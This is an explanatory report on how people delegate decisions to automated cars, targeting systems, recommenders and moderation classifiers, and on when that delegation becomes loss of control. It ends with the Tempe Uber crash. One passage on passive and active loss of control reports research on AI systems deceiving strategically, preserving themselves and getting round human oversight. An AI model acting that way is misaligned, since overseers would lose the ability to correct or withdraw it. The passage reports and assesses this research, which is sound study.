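# Delegation and loss of human control in automated driving, weapons, recommendation and content moderation

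## How people hand decisions to automated systems

Delegating to an automated system means letting a machine make a decision that a person would otherwise make, while keeping the ability to direct the machine, check it and take the decision back. Drivers let their cars steer and brake, and some taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Armed forces use software to propose targets, and some weapons find and attack targets on their own after launch. Social media companies use software to rank what each user sees and remove posts that break their rules. In all of these cases somebody keeps formal authority over the machine, but whether that person has the time and information to use it depends a good deal on which part of the decision the machine makes.

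### Sensing, deciding and acting

Engineers treat an automated decision as a loop. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into sensing (picking up what matters in the surroundings), decision-making (working out what to do next) and intervention (doing it). The cycle repeats until the system reaches its goal. Adaptive cruise control, which is common in ordinary cars, has all three steps. A radar measures the gap to the car ahead, software compares it with the gap the driver chose and decides whether to speed up or slow down, and the engine or brakes respond. The radar then measures again. The driver sets the speed and gap at the start, takes no part in the loop while it runs, and can end it by tapping the brake.

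The goal comes from outside the loop. Chin and colleagues call whoever sets the goal the "entity" and distinguish it from the system it uses to reach that goal. An entity may be a person, a company, or a looser group such as a research community. Goals also come in layers. Keeping a steady distance from a lorry serves the larger goal of getting to work, and a driver who has handed over the first goal still decides on the second. Chin and colleagues therefore hold that losing control at a low level need not mean losing it at a higher one.

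Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four stages, which are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A night-vision display only acquires information for a driver. A program that estimates how likely an airline passenger is to be a smuggler does the analysis and leaves the search to a border officer. Cruise control does all four, but only for speed. Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. A driver who stops steering, for example, has to watch the machine steer.

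Delegation is easy to overlook when software only gathers and filters information, because a person still makes the final choice. An officer who studies a map of suspected enemy positions, for example, sees only the positions that the software marked. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, counts filtering and transforming data as automation and recommends that designers show users when data are incomplete, uncertain or invalid.

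### Ten levels and four roles

The best-known scale of delegation comes from underwater engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Cloudy water hid the work from the cameras, and the link to the surface added delay and noise, so it made sense to let a computer run short parts of the job under an operator's supervision. The report arranged the possible divisions of labour between human and computer on a ten-level scale. In the table below, the left-hand columns follow the FAA's later wording, and the right-hand column reduces the ten levels to four human roles.

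| Level | What the computer does | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Doing |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Doing |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Doing |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Doing |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Approving |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Vetoing |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Setting goals or limits in advance |
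| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Setting goals or limits in advance |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program finds that necessary | Setting goals or limits in advance |
| 10 | Acts without human intervention | Setting goals or limits in advance |

"Doing" covers everything from unaided work to following a suggestion, because the person still performs the action. The software already considerably influences the decision at level 3, where the person never sees the options it discarded.

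Approval and veto are adjacent on the scale but differ in what happens when the person does nothing. A system that needs approval acts only after a person says yes, so a distracted operator causes a delay. A system subject to a veto acts unless a person says no in time, so a distracted operator has in effect agreed. Neither default is safer in general. Automatic emergency braking would be useless if it had to wait for the driver's approval, but most people would be alarmed by a police search that went ahead unless somebody objected within ten seconds.

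Military drones use the same arrangements under other names. In the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, distinguishes direct control, in which the operator works the aircraft, from "management by consent", in which the system reaches a decision and the operator approves it. Under "management by exemption", the system begins to carry out its decision and the operator can override it. This is a weaker veto than the one at level 6, because the operator has to interrupt an action already under way. It may be good enough for a change of course, but may well not be for the release of a weapon.

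A person who sets a goal in advance, or a limit such as a speed, area, period of time or probability, decides about a class of cases rather than any single case. *Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner, 2019) describes border police who receive a computed probability that each airline passenger belongs to some criminal group, and who choose the probability at which they will check a passenger. That threshold determines who gets a closer look on every flight, including passengers about whom no officer has formed an opinion.

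These roles define who may do what, but not how well they do it. A person can approve every proposal without examining any, which Wagner calls quasi-automation. People also tend to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it, a tendency known as automation bias. Lawyers and diplomats call for a stronger standard, meaningful human control. Roughly, this means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and that someone understands the system and can answer for it.

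People have long argued about how far up the scale a given task should go. Wagner traces the standard method for deciding to a list Paul Fitts published in 1951, which sorted abilities by whether people or machines do better at them and put judgement on the human side. The FAA similarly advises designers to automate only what machines do well and to leave tasks that call for flexibility in unpredictable surroundings to the user. For decisions with greater uncertainty and risk, it advises them to stop at level 4, where the system suggests a preferred option. Taken literally, that advice would keep driverless taxis off the road. It suits a control room, where somebody has time to weigh a suggestion, much better than a car, where there is no time to do so if a child runs out in front.

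The argument over automating decisions is only partly about what the software can do. Wagner notes that some politicians want Facebook to find and remove terrorist content automatically, while a Council of Europe expert group holds that only humans should make such decisions. The two sides could agree on how accurate the software is and still disagree about whether to let it decide.

Moving up the scale often takes nothing away from the person, although a single scale implies that it always does. Anti-lock brakes rank near the top because they release and reapply the pressure on a skidding wheel many times a second without asking the driver, yet they leave the driver better able to steer. The four functions described by Parasuraman and colleagues solve part of this problem, because a system can rank high on carrying out an action and low on choosing it.

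### The four systems in outline

Carmakers and regulators usually classify driving automation by SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering association's standard that runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself wherever a typical driver could). At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, handles whatever the system misses and takes over at once when necessary. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving under set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The driver may stop supervising but must take over when the system issues a request. At Level 4, the system also handles its own failures, normally by bringing the car to a safe stop, and everyone inside is a passenger. Driverless taxis are Level 4 and often have a remote assistant who gives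 the car guidance but does not normally steer it. Level 2 and Level 3 systems disengage immediately when a person asks to take over, but a Level 4 system may delay, for instance in the middle of a tight bend. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, call the SAE scheme today's prevalent taxonomy and report complaints that its middle levels cause the most confusion, because some Level 2 systems now change lanes on their own and let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which makes them look much like Level 3 to a driver.

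Militaries use two kinds of automated targeting system. The first proposes targets. It searches material such as drone video, intercepted communications and location records for patterns that its designers or its training data associate with an enemy, and produces a list of people, vehicles or buildings. The machine does the sensing, the analysis and much of the choosing, but an officer approves or rejects each entry, and other people plan and carry out the attack. The second kind is a weapon that selects and attacks targets itself. Once a person activates it, its sensors search for something that matches a stored description, such as the signal of a particular type of radar, and it strikes the match with no further human decision. People decide beforehand what kind of target it may attack, in what area and for how long. Some of these weapons are defensive, such as the ship-mounted guns that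 shoot down incoming missiles, where a crew would have only seconds to approve each shot.

A recommender is the software that fills a feed on a video site or social network. It first narrows millions of available items to hundreds of candidates using simple signs of relevance, such as which accounts the user follows or what similar users watched. A statistical model then predicts how likely the user is to click on each candidate, watch it to the end, share it or hide it. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results to get a score, so a share might count several times as much as a click. Finally, it ranks the items by score and applies some rules, such as not showing the same author five times in a row. The user's response becomes data for the next round. Nobody approves each individual feed, or could. The company's engineers choose the weights, which makes the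 total score a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the system maximises in place of what the company or the user wants. Users have some influence through what they follow, hide and linger on, though they are unaware of much of it.

Content moderation starts with a classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a post breaks a particular rule. The company sets thresholds on that probability. Above a high threshold, the software removes the post automatically. In a middle band, it sends the post to a queue for a human moderator to decide. Below that, the post stays up unless users report it. An author who disagrees with a removal can appeal, and a person or another program reviews the decision. Raising a threshold reduces the number of posts wrongly flagged but lets more violations through. The FAA warns that even a very sensitive alarm produces mostly false alarms when the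 event it detects is rare, and this applies to classifiers too. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million break a rule, and a classifier catches 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It flags 950 posts that break the rule and 9,990 that don't, so only about 9 percent of its flags are correct. The review queue exists largely to sort these out, and its length depends on where the company sets the thresholds.

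### Whose control

Asking whether "humans" control any of these systems makes little sense without specifying which humans. Chin and colleagues define control relative to a party, so one group may have control in a situation where another has lost it. SAE International goes further and discourages using the unqualified term "control" in discussions of driving, partly because saying that the driver "does not have control" can wrongly suggest that humans have no authority left.

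The person at the controls is the driver, the remote assistant, the officer who approves a target or the moderator working through a queue. They handle one case at a time, often quickly. Their title does not always reflect what they are doing. SAE International defines roles by the manufacturer's design rather than the person's performance, so a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat is still classed as the "fallback-ready user".

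The operating company, or in the military case the armed service and its suppliers, has broader control than that person. For example, a company can stop a whole fleet of cars, while a driver can stop only one. The company also chooses what a recommender maximises and sets a classifier's threshold, and it can change either for every user overnight without its staff looking at any posts. For cars, the manufacturer also decides which SAE level a feature has and under what conditions it may operate.

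A regulator, or in war a commander, decides whether the system may run and on what terms. They have wide authority, but they learn what the system does mainly from the people who operate it.

Automated decisions also affect people such as pedestrians, the occupants of a building on a target list, and the author of a deleted post. Some of those affected also control the system in a limited way, as the user of a feed does, while others have no control. The author of a deleted post can appeal after the removal, but a pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless car cannot change its settings and usually had no say in putting it on the road.

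## What separates delegation from loss of control

People often delegate without losing control. A patient under anaesthetic cannot intervene in an operation, but chose the surgeon, agreed to the procedure and can refuse the next one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people, because they may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

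Loss of control occurs when the people who are supposed to direct a system can no longer set its goals, correct it or withdraw it in practice, though they usually keep the formal right to do so. Researchers disagree about what else people need, besides this right, to stay in control.

### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is any state of the world that somebody wants. People don't control whether they win an honest lottery, because luck is not reliable, or whether the sun rises, because it does so whatever they do. The reliability required depends on the goal. Working 95 percent of the time may be acceptable for a server, but hardly for brakes.

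In the formal version of the definition, f(g, s) = yes when g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably reach it. Somebody controls g if they have at least one system s for which f(g, s) = yes. They can therefore control g without controlling h, even if h is a step towards g. A commuter whose train line has closed no longer controls whether they catch the 8.10 train, but if there is a bus, they still control whether they get to work.

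This definition doesn't mention control of the machine. Someone can direct a machine perfectly and still not get what they want, and people can lose control without any machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with fake evidence made by AI, where judges may no longer be able to reach sound verdicts even though no AI runs the court.

Chin and colleagues list four things that anyone in control needs. The first is the ability to set goals and change them. A parliament loses this ability completely if it cannot convene, and in one area if it is deadlocked over a single bill. A tourist who refuses to leave a blocked road to the airport has set a goal but cannot revise it, and so loses the holiday. Goals can also drift. Someone who watches extremist videos for months may come to want things they would once have rejected. Chin and colleagues count this as a failure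 if the new goals are unattainable or threaten higher ones, but someone still has to decide which goals are higher, and the viewer may sincerely disagree.

The second is a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A bus company that plans its routes from app data will miss elderly passengers who don't use the app, so its decisions start from biased data. Decisions fail when people freeze, stick to a plan that new information contradicts, or misunderstand what they are dealing with. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued in 1970 that a good controller must contain a model of the thing it controls. Interventions fail when they come too late or in the wrong place, so a driver with good brakes can still fail to stop in time by braking half a second late.

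The third is what Ashby called requisite variety, meaning enough different responses for the different things that can go wrong. If a process can fail in twelve ways that each need their own remedy, an operator with five remedies cannot fix at least seven of them. Speed and volume matter as well. An office that can easily answer one request for information may miss its legal deadline if a thousand arrive at once. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will do. In 2014 the Swiss air force had aircraft but flew them only during business hours, so it had to call on France and Italy when an incident occurred outside those hours.

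The same reasoning applies to human supervisors. If an assembly process is too complicated for its supervisor, that person may not know what to do, do nothing, and so drop out of the process. Chin and colleagues call this a predictable failure, because anyone could have foreseen it by comparing the task with the person's abilities.

The fourth is alignment between the goals of the parts and those of the whole. If a delivery company pays drivers a bonus for every barcode scanned at the right address, a dishonest driver can earn the bonus and still keep the parcels. Two managers can also undo each other's work if one keeps hiring to raise output while the other keeps dismissing people to cut costs.

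Alignment and variety are in tension. If a company dictated every turn its drivers make, they could not get round a closed road. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which people must give up some control at a low level to keep it at a higher one. Delegation is therefore often a way of gaining control, as when a company delivers more parcels by letting its drivers choose their routes.

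This account explains well why goals go unmet, but it is less helpful when a system meets its goals and nobody understands how, or nobody will answer for the results. For example, an army could destroy all its intended targets using software that none of its officers understood, and many people would still say that the officers' control was incomplete.

### Responding to reasons

Campaigners against autonomous weapons named the missing element "meaningful human control". Wood (2026) traces the phrase to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, which in 2013 called on the British government to require such control over individual attacks. The group did not explain the phrase in detail. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now prefers "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which is no more precise.

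*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most influential definition of meaningful human control. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are morally responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees somebody in trouble in the street may fully accept that they ought to go out and help, but be unable to. The process behind their inaction does not respond to reasons, so they are not to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this theory to processes that run partly through a machine, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

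They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. Borrowing from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, they require it to respond correctly even if the facts were different. For example, a device that tells a soldier whether there are children at a target would have to report them if they were there, and report none if they were not. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but only because most of the wolves in its pictures stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf, because it was responding to the snow.

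The condition does not specify whose reasons count. For an automated car, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest counting the traffic rules set by public authorities and some unwritten driving conventions, but perhaps not an individual driver's interpretation of them. A car that prevents its owner from speeding may therefore be under meaningful human control, though not the owner's. They add that engineers can satisfy the condition by changing the car's surroundings instead of the car itself. For example, a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may be acceptable on a road without them.

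The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Both parts have to come together in one human being. Suppose that programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Each has half of what is necessary, and nobody satisfies the condition. (Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, which a later section takes up.)

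On this view, putting a person in the loop does not guarantee that they have control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an operator whose only job is to push a button by reflex when a light comes on. The operator causes the action but has neither the information nor the options to control it. Someone who is absent at the time can also have control. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system has a duty to check beforehand that it will let them do what they ought to do, because it will be too late to find out in an emergency.

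Wood objects that tracking demands too much of machines. Someone who sets an office thermostat to 72°F (22°C) controls the temperature, but no thermostat responds to moral reasons. A smarter thermostat might learn how warm its owner feels and cool the room when the owner wears a thick jumper. If a colleague whose medical condition makes cold rooms dangerous comes in for a meeting, the thermostat cools the room anyway. Wood maintains that the owner has merely forgotten about the colleague and still controls the thermostat, even if the owner can change the setting only early in the morning.

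Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly answer this by asking only for a reasonable degree of reliability and by not requiring the machine's purpose to be good. In their view, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has it under meaningful control, because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad. They still disagree with Wood about what people control. For Wood, people control the processes they set in motion but never fully control the outcomes. The owner therefore controls the setting in the morning, but nobody controls the temperature at noon, when the colleague is shivering. How much that lack of control matters depends on how likely it is that something important will change between morning and noon.

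Wood's main thesis is that nobody needs to supervise a weapon while it operates if the people who launch it understand it well enough to predict roughly what it will do and have set suitable limits on where, when and against what it may act. Wood adopts the philosopher Sean Welsh's distinction between a "policy loop", in which people write the rules, and a "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and argues that people need to be only in the policy loop. Wood assumes that users act in good faith and excludes weapons that keep learning after launch.

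### Formal and real authority

An officer who must approve every proposal has the last word but may not control the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

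In their model, a principal has the right to choose a project and an agent can suggest one. The principal learns enough to judge the projects with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. An informed principal chooses for themselves. An uninformed principal does better to accept an informed agent's suggestion than to choose blindly. So the agent decides in fact whenever the principal is uninformed and the agent is informed, which happens with probability

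(1 − E) × e.

Suppose the agent is informed 95 percent of the time (e = 0.95). If the principal is informed 90 percent of the time, the agent decides in 0.10 × 0.95, or about 10 percent, of cases. If the principal is informed only 5 percent of the time, the agent decides in 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, of cases, even though the rules are the same and the principal still signs everything.

A good agent also weakens the principal's motive for staying informed. Suppose the principal gains B from their own best choice and an average of αB from the agent's, and the agent is informed with probability e. Becoming informed is then worth (1 − αe)B to the principal. With α = 0.9, this is 0.55B if the agent is informed half of the time, but only 0.145B if the agent is informed 95 percent of the time. If checking takes effort worth 0.3B, the principal will check the first agent and trust the second.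 The same reasoning applies to software that has no interests of its own, provided it is right often enough that checking it seems a waste of time.

Real authority can shift in this way without loss of control. A homeowner who knows nothing about wiring leaves nearly every choice to the electrician, but can get a second opinion or hire somebody else. Principals begin to lose control when they could not inform themselves even if they wanted to and have nobody else to ask.

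Wagner's quasi-automation, in which a person only rubber-stamps a machine's decisions, is the extreme case. Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising it. Four concern working conditions: how much time the person has, how well qualified they are, whether they get support for demanding work, and whether they have to adapt to the system or it was built to serve them. Two more are whether they have access to all the relevant information, and whether they have the authority to change decisions and have sometimes used it. The last is liability. If someone carries a lot of the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented, the organisation may be employing them to take that blame.

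The border police who search airline passengers flagged by software meet several of these criteria. The EU's border agency has said that a guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Officers may in theory ignore the software, but Wagner thinks they are highly unlikely to do so. Police forces also use the searches to test whether the software is picking out the right people, so officers have a further reason to carry out each one. Formally, though, a human still makes the decision, which matters legally because EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. An organisation can try to escape those rules by adding a person, but European data protection authorities have said that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

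A good reviewer might look much like a rubber stamp under Wagner's test of how often people disagree with the machine. If the software is right 98 percent of the time, even a perfect reviewer will overrule it in only 2 percent of cases. An inspector therefore has to know how often the machine is wrong and whether the reviewer overrules it in those cases.

Wood reaches a similar view about military systems by distinguishing "will-extending" from "will-offloading" systems. A soldier who decides to destroy the tanks in a certain area, and sends a weapon that can do so, extends their will through it. An analyst who defers to a computer's list of targets offloads theirs, even though the analyst approves every strike and the soldier's weapon acts alone. This reverses the usual ranking, in which approving each action counts as more control than setting limits in advance. Wood accepts that design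 and training affect whether a decision-support system extends or offloads its user's will. The reversal is therefore a reason for caution about approval but doesn't justify removing it, since people can set limits as thoughtlessly as they approve proposals.

### Passive and active loss

The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes between passive and active loss of control (summarised in Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, 2026). In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI because they trust it or because their competitors are doing so, and the decisions then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee effectively. In active loss of control, the AI system behaves in ways that get round or oppose human oversight, whether or not anyone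 designed it to.

Passive loss of control can happen even when the machine neither resists nor malfunctions. An organisation can lose control of a system that does exactly what it was built to do if its staff can no longer tell whether that is still the right thing to do. Today's automated cars, recommendation feeds and moderation classifiers can therefore cause passive loss of control. Slow change of this kind across a whole society is called gradual disempowerment.

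We can learn little about passive loss of control from evidence about active loss. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties that might lead to active loss, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, in systems available up to mid-2025. They judged the risk "weakly plausible", largely because the experiments took place in artificial settings. They left out passive loss, which requires no deception, so their verdict doesn't measure the risk of losing control in general.

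Uuk and colleagues also describe four types of control distinguished by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. If a passenger tells a driverless car on a motorway to stop, a car under explicit control follows the instruction literally and stops in its lane. Under implicit control, it applies some common sense and pulls over first. Under what Uuk and colleagues call intention-based control, it infers that the passenger feels ill and drives to the next services. Under "delegated control", it doesn't wait for an instruction but acts on its prediction of what the passenger would approve of. The car becomes more useful and harder to predict at each step. The last type goes well beyond ordinary delegation because the passenger no longer sets the goal. Uuk and colleagues accept Yampolskiy's view that handing over all decisions in this way would amount to losing control.

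Uuk and colleagues report a scheme by Stix and colleagues that grades losses of control by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the consequences. A "deviation" is low on both. A "bounded" loss is severe, but people can end it, while a "strict" loss is severe and hard to end. If a fleet of driverless taxis blocks a city's streets for an afternoon, that might be a bounded loss if the company can recall the cars, and a much worse one if it cannot.

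### Five questions about control

Together, these accounts suggest a test that works for cars, weapons, feeds and moderation. The test is whether a given person can set the goal, see what happens, judge it in time, change the outcome, and withdraw the delegation without undue hardship. These five criteria are this report's synthesis and do not appear as a set in any of the accounts.

The question about goals comes from Chin and colleagues. The questions about seeing and changing correspond to the two ends of their loop, and Wagner's criteria of information and authority describe the same things for a person at a desk. The question about judging in time combines the understanding that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven demand with Aghion and Tirole's E. It adds a time limit because people who would understand a decision after an hour's study do not understand it in ten seconds. The question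 about withdrawal comes from Sienicki and Sienicki's replacement options and from persistence. It includes the cost because a company that would have to close down to switch a system off has little practical ability to do so.

Someone can answer "no" to several of these questions and still be delegating successfully. A patient under anaesthetic cannot see, judge or change anything during the operation, but set the goal beforehand. That is tolerable because the patient had time to choose well and because surgeons answer to others who can judge their work. If nobody in charge can set the goal, change the outcome or withdraw, they have lost control, however well they can see what is happening. If they can do all three but cannot see or judge what is happening, they have no way of knowing when to act, like the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model. Withdrawal helps least where mistakes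 are irreversible, because grounding a weapon after it has hit the wrong building cannot save the people it killed.

The answers to the test depend on which person it is applied to. The table applies it to the border searches. Wagner's description most directly supports the entries for the officer, and most of the other entries are inferences from how such a system works.

| Can they... | Officer at the gate | Police who set the threshold | Traveller |
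|---|---|---|---|
| set the goal? | No | Yes | No |
| see what happens? | The traveller and the flag, but perhaps not the grounds for it | The results of searches, but not the offenders nobody searched | Only the search |
| judge it in time? | Rarely | Yes, for later flights | No |
| change the outcome? | On paper | Yes, for later flights | Not before the search |
| withdraw at a bearable cost? | No | Yes, while officers can still choose whom to search without the software | Only by not flying |

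In this system, police officers at the gate have little control over the search in front of them, while those who set the threshold have a good deal of control over searches in general. But even they learn only whether the people searched were carrying anything, and nothing about the people let through, unless officers also search some of those people at random.

Whether control has been lost also depends on the level of the goal. If a delivery company's driver loses control of a lorry, the company can send another and the parcels still arrive. If an earthquake stops most of its drivers, the company loses control of its deliveries too. Such widespread failures are more likely with automated systems than with people, because a whole fleet may run the same software and make the same mistake on the same day.

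A person can pass the test and still do harm, because it measures only whether somebody is in control, not whether they should be or whether they will be held accountable for the results.

### Is control good, and did anyone ever have it?

The phrase "loss of control" implies that control is good. Chin and colleagues report an objection from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who points out that self-control is usually good but control over other people, as in slavery, is not. Chin and colleagues' definition avoids part of the problem because it is about reaching goals and does not require domination. But the objection applies to some of the systems discussed here. A company with firm control over its recommender has considerable influence over what its users read, and users might reasonably want the company to have less. Likewise, most people would be glad if a car refused to let a drunk owner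 drive. Whether a "yes" in the test is good therefore depends on who gives it and what they have authority over.

Others reply that people can't lose control they never had, an argument Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee (2021). Chin and colleagues also discuss a related argument by Watson and Brezovec (2025), who hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a complex system such as politics, never command it, and who recommend observing how the system works and shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues answer that this is already a form of control if it reliably leads to the desired results. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. If control had to be complete, nobody would ever have had any, and the word could no longer distinguish a driver on a dry road from one skidding on ice.

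The word "loss" fits automated driving better than recommendation or content moderation. Drivers controlled their cars before software steered them, so it makes sense to ask what they have given up. But no editor ever chose what each user of a social network saw, and no moderator ever read every post before it appeared, so those systems have no earlier state of full human control to return to. It is more useful to compare the control people have with the control they claim to have, or that the law and the public expect of them.

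## Drivers who supervise a car that drives itself

A driver who uses a Level 2 system has to catch its mistakes. People are bad at watching for things that rarely happen, so a driver's supervision can get worse as the system improves and makes fewer mistakes.

### How supervision decays

People get worse at detecting rare signals during a long watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s, after radar operators began to miss faint echoes late in their shifts. His volunteers watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps and missed more of them as the session went on.

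Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why automation often leaves people with this kind of work. Designers automate a task because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave those operators the parts they could not automate, including checking that the machine works. But the designers chose the machine because it does the job better than the operators, who may therefore be unable to tell when it is doing the job badly. The machine also tends to fail in unusual conditions, so the operators must handle the hardest cases, often with little recent practice (a later section covers the loss of skill).

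A driver can be looking at the road and still lack the situation awareness needed to take over. Someone with good situation awareness knows what is around them, understands what it means and can predict what will happen next. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task and an advisory program to help with it, then made the program fail. People who had left more of the task to the program understood the situation less well and took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive thinking, because people who watch a machine choose don't have to work out the situation themselves.

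A driver's supervision might decay as follows. A new user watches closely for the first few trips and finds nothing to correct. Checking seems wasted effort, so the driver glances at a message, and nothing bad happens. The glances get longer. One day a stationary car is ahead, and the driver has to look up, recognise the hazard and work out whether the system will brake, as it always has before. Waiting another second is normally the right decision, but this time it makes the takeover late. A driver who then swerves without knowing what is in the next lane may also take over wrongly.

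Studies of drivers on real roads support much of this account. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, reviewed them in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Drivers using Level 2 systems were more likely than other drivers to do something else while driving, and they looked away from the road for longer. Some of this inattention is mind-wandering and some is deliberate misuse. For example, a driver who crashed in Mountain View, California, was playing a game on a phone.

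### How long it takes to regain control

Researchers usually measure takeover time in a simulator. The car drives itself while the participant reads or plays a game, an alarm sounds, and the computer records when the participant steers or brakes. In a 2019 meta-analysis of these experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a device such as a phone.

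Drivers need time after grasping the wheel before they drive well. Merat and colleagues (2014) returned control to drivers in a simulator, either at regular intervals or after they had looked away from the road for some time, and measured how steadily they then steered. Citing this and other studies, Wagner estimates that drivers need around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 76 metres in 2.5 seconds, 306 metres in 10 seconds and 1.2 kilometres in 40 seconds.

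Wagner infers that a driver would struggle to help in any emergency that requires a response within 10 seconds. That is plausible for people who have stopped following the traffic, but too pessimistic for people who are watching it, since attentive drivers routinely brake for hazards within a second or two. The experimental results are also too optimistic in one way, because an alarm sounds in most of the experiments, while a Level 2 system gives no warning of an obstacle it has failed to detect.

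George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, studied silent failures of this kind. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets drove along a rural road, overtaking slower vehicles amid oncoming traffic. They controlled only the steering, and their speed was fixed at 50 km/h. In each of eight automated runs, the system steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected one, and the car would have hit the motorcyclist unless the driver intervened. In half of the runs, the driver and the system both applied force to the steering wheel continuously ("haptic shared control"). In the other half, the system steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough, then gave up control completely ("traded control").

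Drivers reacted faster under shared control, used less force and came less close to a collision. After each run, they rated from 1 to 10 how much they felt in control, understood by the car and responsible for the driving. Drivers who felt more in control reacted more slowly, the opposite of what George and colleagues had expected. The researchers suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which makes drivers feel more in control. Complacency is a less likely explanation, because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings for control.

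The data confirmed only one of the 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings: drivers felt better understood when their steering conflicted less with the system's, even though the system only followed a pre-recorded path and could not understand them. Participants also felt highly responsible in both modes. Being told that they were responsible seems to have been enough to make them feel so, whether or not the system left them well able to act. The sample was small and came mostly from a university, each person drove for only about 14 minutes, and everyone knew that the system might fail. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how attention fades over months of ownership, but it is a good reason not to rely on drivers' own reports that they are in control.

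### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test a self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system did all the driving on routes that Uber had mapped in advance. This made it more ambitious than a Level 2 system, but the operator in the driver's seat had the same job as a Level 2 driver.

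The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), except for the time of the alert and the system's disengagement, which come from *Blind Spot*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at 45 mph (72 km/h) | Looks down towards a phone |
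| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | Reclassifies her, including as an unknown object and a bicyclist, without predicting her path correctly | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent and that its permitted braking cannot prevent it | Looking down |
| About 1 | Has not yet sounded an alert | Looks up |
| About 0.2 | Alerts the operator that it is slowing down | Looking at the road |
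| 0.02 | Disengages because the operator has taken the wheel | Begins to steer left |
| 0 | Disengaged; the car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Steering |

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it started tracking her afresh, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard if doing so could only make a crash less severe, and left such cases to the operator. The operator had been streaming a television show and had looked away for long periods throughout the trip. The car had driven itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a familiar route. It was more than 100 metres from Herzberg when the system first detected her. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

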